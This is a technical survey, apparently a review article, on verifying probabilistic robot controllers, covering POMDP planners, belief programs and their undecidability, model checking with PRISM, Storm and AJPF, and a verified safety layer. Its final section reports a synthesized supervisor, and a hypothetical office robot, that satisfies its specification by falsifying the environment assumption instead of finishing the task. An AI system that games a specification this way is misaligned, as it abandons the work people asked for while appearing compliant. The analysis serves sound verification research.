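| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The more reliable a default is, the less a single failed search should reduce the robot's confidence in it. If textbooks were in the main library 99% of the time, a robot that found nothing in one sweep should usually search there again. REBA's planner cannot account for how reliable a default is because its defaults have no probabilities. *REBA* presents this lack of probabilities as an advantage.

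The missing state also affects when the robot stops searching. In the two-cell room, the robot could ignore all its sensors, try twice to move to cell 0, grasp twice, try twice to move to cell 1, grasp twice, and finish. According to the POMDP, this plan ends with the book in the hand with probability at least 0.975 from any physical state. It is worth about 80 after subtracting costs and applying the example's discount of 1% per step. (This assumes that `finish` leads to the absorbing state and that holding the book earns the reward in either cell, as intended in the article.) Finishing immediately with a belief p of holding the book is worth 200p − 100, which is less than 80 unless p is at least 0.9. An optimal policy therefore never gives up the search and finishes only when the robot is fairly sure that it has the book.

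If the book is in another room, the robot keeps searching until something outside the policy stops it, or until it wrongly believes that it is holding the book. A robot following the plan above would finish empty-handed, with a belief of at least 0.975 that it was holding the book. *REBA* also describes the executor as giving up after several attempts. For this POMDP, that would require a separate limit on the number of steps or a policy that is far from optimal.

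A designer who has no probability for the default can still guarantee a worst-case limit on the chance of a false report. Suppose the robot reports the book absent only after every test in a full sweep is negative. If the book is in the library, one sweep misses it with probability 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4.3%. Requiring two negative sweeps lowers this to about 0.2%, provided that the errors are independent. These figures don't depend on how often textbooks are in the library. However, when the book is elsewhere, the longer search raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 19% to 34%, and the robot has to retest any cell that gives one.

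### The theorem that is missing

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem of roughly the kind REBA needs, but for robots that learn their skills by trial and error. It divides a task into subtasks, each with a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. A simple high-level model assigns each subtask c a success probability p_c and treats any failure as final. By Theorem 1, the robot completes the whole task with at least the probability this model predicts if, from every entry state of each subtask c, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p_c.

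The idea behind the proof is simple when the robot follows a fixed sequence of subtasks. Every exit state the robot can reach is an entry state of the next subtask, so the next success probability applies and the designer can multiply the probabilities along the plan. The designer can also work backwards from an overall target, as Neary and colleagues do, to compute the success probability each subtask needs. For four actions and a target of 0.95, giving each action the same probability yields 0.987, as before.

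Unlike a probabilistic bisimulation, the theorem doesn't require equal probabilities. If the robot reaches the kitchen with probability 0.990 from one office cell and 0.995 from another, the designer can use 0.990 for both. In one experiment, before running the robot in a new environment, Neary and colleagues correctly predicted that a combination of previously trained skills would meet its target there.

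REBA doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ends a subtask as soon as the robot reaches an exit state. In REBA, the commitment ends the subtask, and it can be wrong. They also require that, for any two subtasks, either all exit states of the first are entry states of the second or none are. A default breaks this condition because moving to the main library can end with the book there or elsewhere, and only states with the book there are entry states for grasping. Finally, a failed subtask ends the whole task in their model, whereas REBA's robot would replan. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also ends the task when a subtask fails, and it counts a subtask that exceeds its time limit as a failure.

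A theorem for REBA would need four premises:

1. Whenever the executor starts an abstract action, the true state is among the states of its POMDP, including states in which a default is wrong.
2. From each of these states in which the action can succeed, the executor completes action i within a time limit with probability at least pᵢ.
3. From each of these states, the executor stops within the time limit, and its report is false with probability at most βᵢ. After a search, the report includes whether the book is in the room.
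4. The controller attempts at most n abstract actions, which is enough to search every place and deliver the book.

By the union bound, if the book is in one of the places, the robot would then deliver it with probability at least:

1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢ

If the book is nowhere in the building, the robot would report failure with probability at least 1 − Σᵢ βᵢ. The textbook task with its detour has six abstract actions, five of which can succeed. With pᵢ = 0.995 and βᵢ = 0.002, the robot delivers the book with probability at least 0.963. This βᵢ is about the chance of missing a book after two sweeps of a four-cell room. After a single sweep the chance is 4.3%, which would be most of a 5% allowance.

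Some of the lemmas for such a theorem already exist. Proposition 2, once repaired, guarantees that the planner's sequence works from at least one state the planner considers possible. Propositions 5 and 6 connect the POMDP's tables to the zoomed rules. Refinement guarantees that a path exists, and this gives a probability bound if the robot always knows its state. If the robot can follow a path that works with probability at least q from wherever it is, the probability that n tries all fail is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Theorem 1 of Neary and colleagues combines the guarantees for individual actions, provided the robot reliably recognises when an action has succeeded.

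Two other lines of work deal with differences between models. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) shows how to turn a policy for a simple model into one for a detailed model, with a measured loss of accuracy. As future work, Hofmann proposes looking for conditions under which a designer could replace a sensor with one that has different errors and still show that the abstract program reaches its goal. The designer would then not have to repeat the whole proof after each hardware change.

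No published lemma proves the first premise for REBA, because zooming removes the states in which a default is wrong. The second and third premises are claims about how a particular policy behaves from every possible starting state, so proving them would require following the policy through all the belief states it can reach. The fourth requires a retry limit, which Algorithm 3 lacks.

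## Can a computer decide whether a program that acts on uncertain beliefs is correct?

No algorithm can decide for every program that acts on uncertain beliefs whether it is correct, even if the robot has no sensors. An algorithm exists for properties that concern a fixed number of steps, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. Without a step limit, designers can still prove bounds for particular programs. These results matter for REBA's executor, which updates its belief state after each small action and stops once a probability passes a threshold.

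### Programs that test the robot's beliefs

To verify such a program, a designer needs a precise account of how actions and sensor readings change a robot's beliefs. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) gives each noisy action two arguments. In `advance(x, y)`, the robot chooses the intended distance x, and chance determines the actual distance y. The robot can't see y, so it can't distinguish `advance(3, 2.8)` from `advance(3, 3.2)`. The designer specifies which actions the robot can't tell apart, and the likelihood ℓ(a, s) of each action a in situation s.

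When the robot is in situation s, each situation s′ that it considers possible has a weight p(s′, s). Its degree of belief in a statement is the total weight of the situations where the statement is true, divided by the total weight of all situations. After an action a, the new weights are:

p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′)

This holds for every action a′ that is possible in s′ and that the robot can't distinguish from a. All other situations get weight 0.

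Bayes' rule follows if a reading leaves the world unchanged and depends only on the quantity the sensor measures. The definition also covers sensors that don't meet these conditions. Suppose a camera detects a book only when the light is on, and the four combinations of light on or off and book present or absent are equally likely. If the camera detects the book, the light must be on. Conditioning only on the book being present would leave the probability that the light is on at 1/2.

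*ALLEGRO* (Belle and Levesque, 2015) uses this logic to build a language for belief programs, whose tests refer only to the robot's degrees of belief. In the paper's example, a robot starts 2 to 12 units from a wall and has to stop 2 to 6 units from it. The robot takes sonar readings until it believes with probability above 0.8 that its distance is within 0.4 units of the expected value. It then moves towards the point 4 units from the wall, and repeats both steps until it believes with probability above 0.8 that it is in the right range.

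Even for this short program, it is hard to tell from the code how long the robot will take. The sonar's errors have a standard deviation of 4 units, so the robot would typically need well over a hundred readings before its first move, but in the run Belle and Levesque print, it moves after two. ALLEGRO also approximates the belief state with a finite sample of possible states. Belle and Levesque argue that the results converge to the exact ones as the sample grows, but with any finite sample, a test may succeed when the exact belief would fail it.

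### A robot that is certain and wrong

Liu and Lakemeyer study a robot that looks for coffee along a line. Its position is h, and the coffee is at position 2. The robot runs this program:

```
while B(h = 2) < 1 do
    while Conf(h, 0.5) ≤ 0.5 do
        sense_coffee
    end
    east(1)
end
```

B(h = 2) is the robot's belief that it is at the coffee. Conf(h, 0.5) is its belief that its position is within 0.5 of the expected position. The robot's beliefs differ from the facts in two ways:

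- The robot starts at 0, but it believes that it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1.
- The sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 at position 2, 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 elsewhere. The robot believes that the sensor is perfect.

It is right about its wheels. `east(1)` moves it one unit with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is.

At the start the expected position is 0.5. Both positions the robot considers possible are within 0.5 of that, so its confidence is 1 and it moves without sensing. After the move its confidence is only 0.5, so it takes a reading. This behavior depends on counting a distance of exactly 0.5 as "within". A later definition in the same paper excludes it, and under that definition the robot would stay at 0 and sense forever.

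| Moment | Actual position | Robot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 in position 0, 0.5 in position 1 |
| After the move | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 in 0, 0.5 in 1, 0.25 in 2 |
| After a positive reading | 1 | 1 in position 2 |
| After a negative reading | 0 or 1 | 1/3 in 0, 2/3 in 1 |

The robot is at position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor gives a false positive there with probability 0.1. So there is a 0.05 probability that, after two steps, the robot is certain it has reached the coffee. Whenever this happens it is wrong, because it can't have moved further than position 1.

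Liu and Lakemeyer consider two properties, both of which they express in a variant of PCTL:

- P1: the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee, with probability greater than 0.05.
- P2: with probability 1, the robot eventually becomes certain that it has reached the coffee.

P1 fails because the probability is exactly 0.05. One printed formula requires only "at least 0.05", but it also fails because the theory specifies only that the robot starts at 0 or somewhere to the left, and from −1 it can't get a positive reading within two steps.

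Liu and Lakemeyer do not work out whether P2 holds, but it takes only four equations. Until the first positive reading, the robot always alternates between one move and one reading. After n negative readings it has a belief of 1/(n + 2) in position 0 and puts the rest in position 1. It gives no probability to having passed the coffee, because it believes that the sensor would have detected it. Let pₕ be the probability that a robot at position h, about to move, will ever get a positive reading:

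- p₃ = ½(0.1 + 0.9p₃), so p₃ = 1/11
- p₂ = ½(0.8 + 0.2p₂) + ½(0.1 + 0.9p₃), so p₂ = 6/11
- p₁ = ½(0.1 + 0.9p₁) + ½(0.8 + 0.2p₂), so p₁ = 111/121
- p₀ = ½p₀ + ½(0.1 + 0.9p₁), so p₀ = 112/121

The sensor never gives a positive reading beyond position 3. The probability that the robot ever becomes certain is therefore 112/121, or about 0.93, so P2 is false.

The program also has a bug. It tests whether the robot is certain of its position only after a move, and the robot is never certain then because each move has two possible outcomes. The robot therefore never stops. If it becomes certain at another time, it drives on and may later get a positive reading at a place where its beliefs make one impossible. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. In Liu and Lakemeyer's logic, every statement of the form "the robot believes φ with probability r" is true after such a reading, including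 the statement that the robot is certain it has reached the coffee.

To fix the bug, the designer can make the robot skip the move when it is certain. The possible outcomes from position 0 are then:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot stops at the coffee | 88/121 ≈ 0.73 |
| The robot stops one unit away, certain that it is at the coffee | 24/121 ≈ 0.20 |
| The robot passes the coffee and never stops | 9/121 ≈ 0.07 |

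Someone who wants coffee cares only about the first outcome, but a formula about belief can't separate it from the second. Liu and Lakemeyer's specification language has no way to make the distinction, because its basic facts are all statements about the robot's beliefs. For the office robot, a designer would also need facts about the world, as in:

`P≤0.01 [ F (B(delivered) = 1 ∧ ¬delivered) ]`

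This limits the probability that the robot is ever certain of a delivery that has not happened.

### Why no algorithm works for every program

In Liu and Lakemeyer's verification problem, a property has to hold in every starting world that fits the designer's description, and for every way of making the program's free choices that depends only on the robot's beliefs. They prove that no algorithm solves this problem for all programs.

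The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and read sequences of letters. Each letter has a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The emptiness problem is to decide whether some sequence of letters leaves the automaton in an accepting state with at least a given probability ξ. No algorithm can do this for every automaton.

Liu and Lakemeyer turn any such automaton into a belief program. One fluent records the automaton's state, and each letter becomes a noisy action. The robot knows the starting state and all the probabilities but gets no sensor readings, so its degrees of belief are exactly the automaton's probabilities. While its belief in being in an accepting state is below ξ, the program lets it perform any of the actions. It can reach a belief of ξ exactly when the automaton has a suitable sequence of letters. An algorithm that verified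 all belief programs would therefore solve the emptiness problem. (The formula in the printed proof requires success for every way of choosing the actions, whereas the argument needs one way that succeeds. Negating "the probability is 0 for every way of choosing" fixes this.)

Liu and Lakemeyer then ask whether simpler actions would help:

| New value of a fluent | Likelihood of each outcome | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
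|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the action and its outcome | May depend on the state | No |
| May also depend on the state, but only locally | Fixed | No |
| Depends only on the action and its outcome | Fixed | Unknown |

The automaton program belongs in the first row because the probabilities of moving depend on the current state. For the second row, Liu and Lakemeyer use automata whose only random step is a fair coin flip, for which the emptiness problem is still undecidable. The coin's probabilities are the same in every state, and the state determines only whether the result has an effect. Because the likelihoods are fixed, sensors can't provide useful information, so uncertain movement alone is enough to make the problem undecidable. In the open case, Liu and Lakemeyer suspect that programs can imitate only some probabilistic automata.

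*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) uses probabilistic automata to show that no algorithm can always decide whether any plan has more than a given probability of success. It proves similar results for POMDPs with no time limit, including problems where the robot has to avoid certain states, as the office robot has to avoid the stairs. The longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, traces the difficulty to problems where the robot acts for an infinite or indefinite time and has only probabilistic information about the state. REBA's executor meets both conditions unless the designer adds a step limit.

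Keeping the model small does not avoid the problem. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs an automaton with 7 states and 5 letters for which no algorithm can answer the emptiness question for every starting distribution. As a belief program, this would be one fixed robot with five actions and seven possible states, far fewer than the office's 272, and only the initial belief would vary.

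The problem is undecidable even if we only want a rough answer. Chatterjee and Chmelík point out in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* that no algorithm can always tell automata that can accept with probability at least 1 − ε from automata that never accept with probability above ε.

Removing free choices, as REBA's executor does by following a fixed policy, does not make verification decidable. A program can replace each free choice with a random signal that the robot can read, such as a die roll that selects the next letter. Every finite sequence of letters then has a positive probability. The robot has a positive probability of reaching belief ξ exactly when a suitable sequence exists, so the question is as hard as before.

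These theorems rule out an algorithm that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be easy to verify. P2 has no step limit, yet four equations were enough to refute it. The equations worked because the coffee program treats infinitely many belief states the same way, and a person noticed this.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Liu and Lakemeyer prove that verification is decidable for properties with a step limit k, such as P1. The property may contain only one probability operator, not one inside another. Each action has finitely many outcomes, so there are only finitely many sequences of up to k actions to examine.

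The remaining difficulty is that there may be infinitely many starting worlds. For example, the coffee robot can start at any position up to 0. Liu and Lakemeyer group these worlds into types. Two worlds have the same type if the same relevant statements are true in both after every sequence of up to k actions. The relevant statements are the initial facts, the conditions on which the sensor's error rates depend, the program's tests and the parts of the property.

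For P1 there are three types: worlds where the robot starts at 0, worlds where it starts at −1, and all the others. Starting at −1 needs its own type because the robot can reach position 1 from there with two successful moves, and the sensor's error rate is different at position 1. For each type, a program builds a finite POMDP and passes it to a model checker. The property holds if it holds for all three types.

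Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, implemented an algorithm that considers longer and longer runs. They tested it on a coffee robot that moves one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The robot believes it is at 0, has an accurate sensor, and can either move or sense at each step. The property to verify is that the probability of the robot becoming certain it has reached the coffee is at most 0.1. The algorithm finds a counterexample after two steps. If the robot starts at 0 and moves once, it reaches position 2 with probability 0.2, and the sensor then confirms its position.

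If the algorithm finds no violation within the maximum number of steps, it returns "unknown". Its correctness theorem, that it reports a violation exactly when one exists, holds only if the maximum can grow without limit. The prototype is far from handling a real search. At four steps, the basic version took half a second and a memory-saving version took more than five minutes. At five steps, both ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB.

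### Proving bounds without a step limit

Verification becomes decidable again if the robot can reach only finitely many belief states and the world has finitely many states. Suppose a book is in one of four cells, and the robot starts with a uniform belief and has a perfect test for each cell. Its belief is always uniform over the cells it has not ruled out, so there are only 15 possible belief states. If the tests were right only 95% of the time, the robot could reach infinitely many belief states.

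A designer could make the number of possible beliefs finite by having the robot round its probabilities after each update. The rounded numbers are then part of the program's memory, and a model checker can analyze the program and the world together exactly. However, the rounded numbers are no longer correct probabilities, so the specification has to include facts about the world.

A step limit can also help prove lower bounds on the probability of properties that have no step limit. If an event happens within k steps with probability at least p, it eventually happens with probability at least p. Starting from 0, the coffee robot becomes certain within 16 steps with probability just over 0.90, so it eventually becomes certain with probability at least 0.9.

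No number of steps gives an upper bound this way, because a robot without a positive reading so far might still get one later. A designer can instead use an invariant, a bound that stays valid from one pass through the loop to the next. For the coffee robot, we can assign a number to each position and check that each number is at least the expected number after one more move and reading, where a positive reading counts as 1. The number for the starting position is then an upper bound on the probability of ever getting a positive reading. The values p₀ to p₃, with 0 for every position beyond 3, pass this check, so the robot becomes certain with probability at most 112/121.

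Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, develop invariants for belief programs in a language called pBLIMP. It has three special statements. `sample` gives a hidden variable a random value, `observe` reveals the value of a hidden variable and updates the belief state, and `infer` chooses a branch according to the probability of a condition. In pBLIMP's notation, slightly simplified, an office robot that searches a one-cell room could run this program:

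```
searching = true;
while (searching) {
    infer (p(book = 1) > 0.05) {
        t = sample(0.95|book> + 0.05|1-book>);
        observe t;
    } else { searching = false; }
}
```

Here `book` is 1 if the book is in the room, and t is the result of a test that is right 95% of the time. When the robot leaves the loop, it reports that the book is absent.

Gürtler and Kaminski's first theorem is about the accuracy of beliefs. Let C(β) be the probability that a program stops with belief state β, and C(β, σ) the probability that it stops with belief state β while the true state is σ. Then:

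C(β, σ) = β(σ) × C(β)

A statement is therefore true in 90% of the runs that end with a belief of 0.9 in it. REBA's formula for wrong commitments requires this calibration.

The theorem requires the initial belief to match the actual distribution of starting states. It also relies on each `sample` statement determining both what happens in the world and what the robot believes can happen. pBLIMP therefore can't directly represent the coffee robot, whose beliefs about its sensor are wrong. REBA's executor does not meet the theorem's conditions either, because it normally resets its belief to uniform before each abstract action.

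The second part of the work is a set of rules for calculating the expected value of a quantity F when a program stops. F is a function of the belief state, such as the probability that the book is in the room. The rules work backwards through the program:

- For `observe`, take the average of F over the possible readings, weighted by their probabilities, with the belief state updated for each reading.
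- For `infer`, use the value for the branch that the current belief state selects.
- For two statements in a row, first calculate the expected value of F before the second statement, then use the result as F for the first.
- For a loop, find an invariant I. Where the loop stops, I must be at least F. Where it continues, I must be at least the expected value of I after one more pass. I is then an upper bound on the expected value of F.

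Gürtler and Kaminski prove that the rules are sound. Their example is a doctor who treats a patient until the probability of illness is at most q, and they prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient is at most q.

The same argument works for the book. Let I be 0.05 while the robot is searching and, once it has stopped, the probability that the book is in the room. If the robot's belief that the book is there is above 0.05, it tests again and I remains 0.05. Otherwise it stops, and I is at most 0.05. The robot therefore falsely reports the book absent with probability at most 0.05, however long it searches. The proof doesn't use the test's error rate, but the robot's model of the test must be right.

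We can also calculate the exact result for this program. Suppose the book is initially in the room with probability 0.9. The robot stops once it has had two more negative readings than positive ones. This happens with probability (0.05/0.95)², or 1/361, if the book is there, and with probability 1 if it is absent. The robot stops in about 10.2% of all runs, and the book is in the room in 2.4% of those. This matches the robot's final belief, 9/370, as the accuracy theorem predicts.

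In the other 90% of runs, the book is in the room and the robot keeps testing forever. The rules count a run that never stops as 0, so a program that always runs forever would satisfy every upper bound of this kind. The designer should add a second exit for when the robot is nearly sure the book is there, and prove separately that the robot stops.

Designers have to find the loop invariants themselves. For programs without loops, the rules produce an explicit formula for a wide class of quantities, so software could apply the rules automatically. Gürtler and Kaminski have not yet implemented the method, and they list finding invariants automatically as a main task for future work.

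## What can model checking establish about a whole controller?

Model checking can establish the probability of every outcome of a whole controller, including outcomes in which the robot makes an error it does not detect. The designer first has to describe the controller and its surroundings as one finite model. For a simplified version of the textbook task, this model is small enough to solve by hand.

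### The textbook task as a Markov chain

Suppose the textbook is in the main library with probability 0.7, in the auxiliary library with probability 0.2, and elsewhere with probability 0.1. The robot searches the main library once and, if it finds nothing, the auxiliary library once. If the book is in the library being searched, the robot finds it with probability 0.9, and there are no false positives. When the robot finds the book, it tries once to grasp it and succeeds with probability 0.9. Once it is holding the book, it always delivers it. After two failed searches, it reports that the book is in neither library.

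This is a Markov chain with 12 states. Three cover the search of the main library, one for each place where the book might be, and another three cover the auxiliary library. The rest are the start, the grasp and four final outcomes. The search states record where the book is, which the robot doesn't know, so that a checker can distinguish correct reports from wrong ones.

Let x(s) be the probability that the robot eventually delivers the book from state s, and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. Then x is 1 for the outcome "delivered" and 0 for the other three outcomes. For every other state:

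x(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

The calculation works backwards from the grasp, where x is 0.9. At the start of a search in the library that contains the book, x is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the book is elsewhere, x is 0. At the start of the task, x is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729.

The same method gives the other outcomes. It also works for a robot that searches each room up to twice before moving on, and so finds a book in the room with probability 0.99:

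| Outcome | One search per room | Two searches per room |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the book | 0.729 | 0.802 |
| It wrongly reports that the book is in neither library | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| It correctly reports that the book is in neither library | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| It finds the book but fails to grasp it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

With one search per room, 47% of the "not found" reports are wrong. With two, 8% are. A second attempt at grasping, instead of a second search, would also raise the probability of delivery to 0.802, but 9% of tasks would still end in a wrong report. A designer who specified only the probability of delivery would see no difference between the two improvements. A second formula separates them:

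`P≤0.05 [ F (reported_absent ∧ in_library) ]`

It is true for the robot that searches twice and false for the robot that grasps twice.

### Larger models and open choices

A designer who uses PRISM does not list the states one by one, but declares variables and writes commands that change them. The search of the main library (room 1) could look like this:

`[search] room=1 & book=1 & !found -> 0.9:(found'=true) + 0.1:(room'=2);`

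If the robot and the book are both in room 1, the search finds the book with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot goes on to room 2. PRISM applies such commands from the starting state until no new states appear. Storm works on the same kinds of model. Instead of setting a threshold, the designer can ask for the probability itself by writing `P=? [ F delivered ]`, or ask for an expected total, such as the average number of searches per task. The second search raises that average from 1.37 to 1.80.

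Model checkers can handle the largest models because their structure repeats. A checker can store the transition probabilities as a decision diagram, a graph that keeps only one copy of any repeated part. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the Bluetooth models, which have ten billion states, as an example.

A designer may leave a choice open, such as which library the robot searches first. The model is then a Markov decision process (MDP), and the checker returns the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making the choice. In this task, the probability of delivery is 0.729 in either order, but starting with the main library takes 1.37 searches on average, compared with 1.82 when starting with the auxiliary library.

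Open choices can also replace probabilities that nobody has measured. If the designer leaves the book's location open, the probability of a wrong report is at most 0.1 with one search per room and at most 0.01 with two, wherever the book is.

Robots already use such calculations while running. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-term project with mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots' control software reran model checking on MDPs as the map of the building changed.

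### Facts the robot cannot see

The standard calculation for an MDP lets each choice depend on the whole state, including facts that are hidden from the robot. Suppose the robot may make two searches, in any rooms. The checker's best strategy is to search the room with the book twice, which leads to delivery with probability 0.802. The robot can't follow this strategy because it doesn't know which room has the book. Its best plan is to search each library once, which leads to delivery with probability 0.729.

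Assuming that the robot can see everything does not invalidate a safety limit. If no strategy that uses complete information has more than a one-in-a-million chance of ending with the robot on the stairs, then no strategy that uses less information does either. But the same assumption may make a claim about what the robot can achieve too optimistic.

A POMDP represents the hidden facts properly, but no algorithm can answer every question about POMDPs that have no step limit. Fixing a policy with finite memory avoids this problem, because the model is then an ordinary Markov chain whose states include the memory's contents. In the textbook example, the memory is a count of failed searches.

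REBA's executor stores a whole belief state, which makes the number of states prohibitive. In the worst case, every sequence of sensor readings leads to a different belief state. After 25 yes-or-no readings there are about 34 million sequences, and combining these with the 272 detailed states of the office gives about 9 billion states. The Bluetooth models were close to this size, but belief states have little of the regularity that made those models manageable.

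Statistical model checking avoids building the state space by simulating the controller many times and counting how often the property holds. About 26,500 independent runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the model is. The method would be practical for estimating REBA's delivery rate, provided that each run has a time limit and the simulator makes any open choices at random or by a fixed rule. It would be of little use for a fall that happens once in a million tasks, because 26,500 runs would probably not include one.

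### Checking a decision-maker's own code

A model of a controller can differ from the program on the robot. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem for the part that makes decisions by checking the program itself. The program is written in Gwendolen, a language in which an agent has beliefs, goals, and plans that are triggered by particular events. A belief is a statement that the program either holds or doesn't, with no probability attached. The checker, AJPF, executes the program in a modified Java virtual machine that returns to every point where events could have gone differently and tries the alternatives.

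Dennis and colleagues replace a detailed model of the physical world with a search over possible sensor inputs. Whenever the program reads its sensors, the checker tries every combination of inputs the designer has allowed. The resulting theorems are about what the agent believes and chooses. The designer proves that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens.

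One example is a rescue robot that looks for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To turn this into a claim about the world, the researchers added three assumptions: the robot sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, its beliefs about its position are correct, and the person doesn't move. A separate theorem prover then automatically proved that the robot finds the person.

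The researchers also checked a satellite control program that came from other work and was not designed for verification. Each satellite had three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and had to reach a position in a formation. Without thruster failures, AJPF needed 33 states and 10 seconds to prove that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, assuming that it always received a plan and always carried it out successfully. When any of the thrusters could fail, the researchers proved the weaker property that the satellite would eventually believe either that it was in position or that a thruster was broken. This took 16,609 states and 79 minutes. They also proved a stronger property, that the satellite repairs the fault and reaches its position, but only for a model in which one thruster could fail. When all three could fail, the model was too large to build in a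 reasonable time.

The checks found errors that simulation and physical tests had missed. In one case, news of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, and the program had no plan for this. The researchers added plans for such cases.

### Adding probabilities to the rules

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) includes probabilities by translating the program of an agent with beliefs and plans into PRISM. The designer supplies a probability for each thing the agent may perceive and each result an action may report, and the calculation uses these numbers without checking them. The program becomes a Markov chain if every plan has its own trigger, or a Markov decision process (MDP) if two plans share a trigger, because the agent then has a choice between them.

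Izzo and colleagues test their method on an unmanned boat that looks for mines. When the boat notices that it has missed part of an area, it can go back at once or wait until the end of the mission. A Markov decision process (MDP) that leaves such choices open has 270,268 states, and in it the boat completes its mission within 100 reasoning cycles with probability at least 0.636, whichever choices it makes. A version without open choices has 157,072 states and gives a probability of 0.639. Building either model took about 38 seconds, and each query after that took about 2 seconds. They therefore suggest that the agent could query the model during a mission to choose the plan most likely to succeed.

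The states of these models record the agent's beliefs and its progress through its plans, but don't separately record the true state of the sea or the mines. So 0.636 is the probability that the boat comes to believe its mission is complete. To find out how often this belief is wrong, a designer would have to add the true state to the model, as in the 12-state chain.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) translates a different agent language, vGOAL, into input for Storm and for NuSMV, which does not handle probabilities. Yang and Holvoet tested the translation on three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse and compete for space. Going from one delivery per robot to three increased the model from 1,799 states to 45,743 and the total time from under 2 minutes to over 7 hours.

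The number of states is a poor guide to the time a check will take, even allowing for the different computers:

| System and checker | Largest model | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, AJPF | 16,609 states | 1 h 19 min |
| Mine-hunting boat, PRISM | 270,268 states | 40 s |
| Warehouse robots, Storm | 45,743 states | 7 h 33 min |

PRISM builds its model from simple commands, while AJPF has to run the agent's program, including its logical reasoning, to reach each new state. In the warehouse example, generating the model took more than nine-tenths of the time. Yang and Holvoet cite an earlier comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to check a property that another checker, SPIN, verified in 65 seconds. Checking REBA would be slow for the same reason, because determining the planner's next action requires running an answer set solver.

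### Verifying a safety layer instead

If the main controller is too complicated to verify, the designer can add a simpler component that overrides it in an emergency. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard software that estimates its position probabilistically. AJPF doesn't support probabilities, so the researchers left the navigation software unverified. They wrote a separate Gwendolen agent with a single plan, which stops the robot if a laser scan shows an obstacle within 5 cm.

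They used AJPF to prove that whenever this agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express deadlines. The property could also hold even if the robot kept moving, because the plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the command. The test environment printed in the paper never produces the input "too close", so an agent with no plans would satisfy the property there.

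A third component passes on the navigation software's speed commands unless the safety agent has asked for a stop. Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that a stop request always sets the speed to zero. In the model, the robot stays still until a message cancels the stop, but in their description of the real component, it moves again once stop requests cease.

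In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time it came too close to an obstacle, including ones the researchers moved while it was driving. The safety agent also intervened repeatedly in simulation, so the unverified software needed supervision. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, for instance in a hazardous place. They also state that they have no guarantee for the combined system.

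Such a guarantee would have to account for faults that affect both parts. Suppose an office robot's executor drives too close to the stairs in one task in 100, and a safety layer fails to notice the stairs one time in 100. The robot is in danger once in 10,000 tasks if these faults are independent, but it could be in danger once in 100 if the same laser fault causes both. In the Safe-ROS prototype, both parts share a laser scanner and a computer.

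### A supervisor that meets its specification by giving up

Designers can also generate a controller directly from a specification, a method called reactive synthesis. The specification requires the controller to satisfy certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. If some controller can meet this requirement in every possible environment, the specification is realizable, and the synthesis tool produces such a controller. The controller should then need no separate proof of correctness.

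Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that such a controller can still abandon its task. They generated supervisors that choose a robot's next action after each success or failure. No supervisor can finish a task if every action fails forever, so the specification must assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. In one version, a "pending" flag recorded that an action had started but not yet succeeded. The assumption ruled out environments in which the flag stayed on forever without a success.

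For a simulated delivery robot, the synthesis tool produced a supervisor that could get stuck in a loop of three states. In the loop, the robot kept trying to put down an item, whether or not this worked, and never retried a movement that was still pending. The movement therefore could not succeed, so the flag stayed on and the assumption was false. The supervisor still satisfied the specification, which requires progress towards the goal only if the assumption is true.

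The office robot could exploit a similar specification. Suppose a designer requires the robot to deliver a book, assuming that a pending grasp eventually succeeds. If the robot fails to grasp the book once and then drives in circles instead of trying again, it makes the assumption false and so meets the specification.

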